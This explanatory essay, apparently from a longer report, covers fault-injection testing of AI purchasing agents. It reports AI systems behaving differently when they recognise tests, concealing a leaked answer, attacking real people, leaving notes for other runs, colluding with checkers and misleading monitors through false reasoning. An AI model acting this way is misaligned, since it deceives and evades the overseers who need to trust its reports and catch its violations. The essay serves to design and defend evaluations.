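| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. A model that holds back because the attack looks too difficult may go ahead if the attack becomes easier, and a more capable next version may go ahead even if it doesn't.

A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, which makes the measured attack rate too high. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. The measured rate can also be too low, because a model may hold back if it thinks its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. The later Claude models raised the possibility much more often.

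AISI therefore can't say whether the later Claude models behave better or just recognize the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, and some arithmetic favors this explanation. If Mythos 5.1 attacked in 60% of the tests it didn't recognize, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognize at least 99.5% of tests to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. If it recognized 90%, its attack rate in the others would be about 3%, still a large improvement.

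The improvement may be smaller elsewhere. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. The two organizations used different scenarios and counted different actions, but the gap between 30% and 0.3% is a good reason not to treat either figure as a forecast.

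### Recognition and concealment

None of these results shows that a model behaved well in a test in order to hide something. A model can recognize a test and carry on as before. It can also become more careful because the test reminds it of the rules, without trying to mislead anyone. A model is deliberately concealing something only if it adjusts what others see to keep them from discovering its actions or goals.

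The July incident involved a lot of deception, but the known targets were outsiders. The investigators could read Mythos 5's plans in its reasoning. The model's false statements about simulated people may have misled it as much as anyone else.

An early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, provides better evidence of concealment. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, summarizing Anthropic's findings, reports that the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. It submitted the answer but widened the stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. At the time, the model showed internal activity associated with avoiding suspicion. Anthropic did not see this behavior in the final version, and is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the task by unwanted means and had no hidden long-term goal.

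The buyer's motive doesn't affect the 37% calculation. If a buyer pays without approval only when it doesn't recognize a test, it passes just as often whether it is scheming or merely more careful in tests. The motive does affect what the company should expect next, because a scheming agent would have a reason to look for ways around any rule the company adds.

### Harm that the experiment doesn't look for

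Even an agent that never recognizes a test can pass it if the company measures the wrong things. Mythos Preview's answer would have passed an accuracy check. In the purchasing team, the buyer could tell Harlow how much the company is willing to pay. Harlow would raise its quote, the order would match the new quote, and the checker would approve the order. No invariant would fail unless one prohibited sharing the budget.

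A deceptive agent can also exploit the mistakes that steady state allows. If the team normally gets 92% of orders right and the company tolerates 90%, the buyer could misdirect nearly one order a day to a vendor it favors without breaching the limit. Honest mistakes would usually be spread across several vendors, so the company should count the wrong orders and check who benefits from them.

The fault model can also miss the harmful condition. Suppose the buyer cheats only on orders above $100,000. A live experiment restricted to orders under $500 would never show this. Testing large orders in a simulation avoids the risk, but gives the buyer more chance to notice that the vendors are invented.

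Earlier tests had not predicted the July incident. Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Mythos 5 found its behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although most of the Opus 4.8 runs ended early because they reached the model's length limit.

A mistake in the test may also have mattered. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions for some runs prohibited access to a network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network. AISI had accidentally made the task in effect impossible, a condition that fault injection can also create.

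### Agents that collude

Suppose the buyer drafts a dishonest order in 2% of requests, and the checker misses 10% of the bad orders a tester gives it. If the two act independently, 0.2% of requests end in a dishonest purchase. If they collude and the checker approves all of the buyer's orders, 2% do.

Fault injection would not reveal that the checker cooperates with the buyer to approve bad orders. To test the checker, the tester replaces the buyer's order with a bad one, which also removes any signal to cooperate that the buyer put in the original. The checker rejects 90% of the injected orders and appears reliable. Testing the buyer alone fails for a similar reason if the buyer drafts dishonest orders only when the checker is there to approve them.

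Collusion therefore differs from a common-cause failure. A checker that misreads a price list the same way the buyer does will also approve the tester's order with that mistake. Colluding agents may handle the same mistake differently depending on who made it.

To look for this difference directly, the company could have people review past orders until they found 50 bad ones that the buyer wrote. At a 2% rate, that would take about two months of requests. A tester would then write 50 similar orders. If the checker approved 45 of the buyer's orders but only 5 of the tester's, its decision would clearly depend on the source. That still wouldn't prove collusion, because two agents built on the same model may find each other's writing persuasive. Pairing the buyer with checkers built on other models would help separate the two explanations.

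Agents have already cooperated without being told to. Hyrax (2026) reports that agents in AISI's July test used a shared code repository to leave instructions for agents in other runs. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* adds that one agent wrote rules for the others, reminding them that they shared a limit on requests. OpenAI's agents did something similar the same month on a much larger scale. These cases show coordination, but they don't show a secret agreement between an agent and the agent meant to check it.

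If an agent reads notes from an earlier run, the company can't treat the two runs as independent. It should erase shared files and memory between runs and check that the agents have no other way to leave messages for later runs.

### Making faults harder to recognize

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. The company could copy faults from its own incident logs, inject them without warning the agents, and use real requests. If the buyer then recognized 50% of tests instead of 95%, the expected number of violations in 1,000 runs would rise from 1 to 10, and the chance of seeing none would fall from 37% to about 0.004%.

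However, making an experiment more realistic can increase its blast radius. UK AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and the agents used it to reach real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they run. The company running the experiment also can't be sure that its agents failed to recognize an unannounced fault, because an agent may notice a test without mentioning it.

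Agents sometimes mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in some real runs. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, so mistaken suspicion doesn't reliably make agents more careful.

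Real use can reveal behavior that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviors appeared only later, during monitored use. The purchasing company should therefore keep counting violations after deployment.

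### Taking the checker offline

A chaos experiment can also inject a fault into oversight, to test whether the agents behave differently when nobody seems to be watching. The company would do this in a sandbox with no internet access and keep a record that the agents can't alter.

The company randomly divides the runs into three groups. In the first, everything works, and in the second, the checker is offline. In the third, something unrelated is offline, such as the service that sends progress reports to staff. This group shows whether agents break rules during any outage, not just the checker's. In every group, the company instructs the buyer to wait for approval even if the checker is unavailable. Without that instruction, a buyer that goes ahead may only be confused about the rule.

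The experimenters should count the unapproved payments the buyer attempts rather than the ones it completes. A working checker stops some of these payments, so more could be completed while the checker is down even if the buyer's behavior stayed the same.

Suppose the buyer attempts an unapproved payment in 1 of 300 runs with the checker working and in 13 of 300 with it offline. If the checker's outage made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 500 experiments. If the unrelated outage produced only one or two attempts, the company would have good evidence that the buyer's behavior depends on the checker. The company wouldn't know why, but it would know not to let the buyer make payments while the checker is down.

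Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the buyer may be reliable or may have recognized an unusually convenient outage as a test. AISI's simulations can't show how much safeguards affect conduct, because the investigators turned off the models' cyber safeguards in every run.

The company should also test whether an agent's explanations mislead the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. Testers could give a monitor transcripts of known violations, half with the agent's explanations and half without. If the monitor catches fewer violations with the explanations, it should judge the actions before it reads the reasoning.

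### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity can provide evidence missing from its words and actions. Mythos Preview's widened margin of error might have looked like ordinary caution, but internal activity linked to avoiding suspicion suggested otherwise. Investigators could similarly check whether the buyer represents a chaos experiment as a test, even if it never mentions a test.

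Such readings are still open to cheema's criticism, since a signal that accompanies a choice doesn't show what the model would have done without that signal. A stronger experiment would weaken the internal signal for "this is a test", repeat the same runs and count violations again. If the buyer's violation rate rose from 0.1% to nearly 2%, its good record probably depended on recognizing tests.

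Weakening the signal might also make the model worse at following instructions, so the investigators would need to compare the results with those from altering some unrelated activity by the same amount. The purchasing company couldn't do any of this if it could reach the model only through another company's web service, so it would have to ask the developer for the results.
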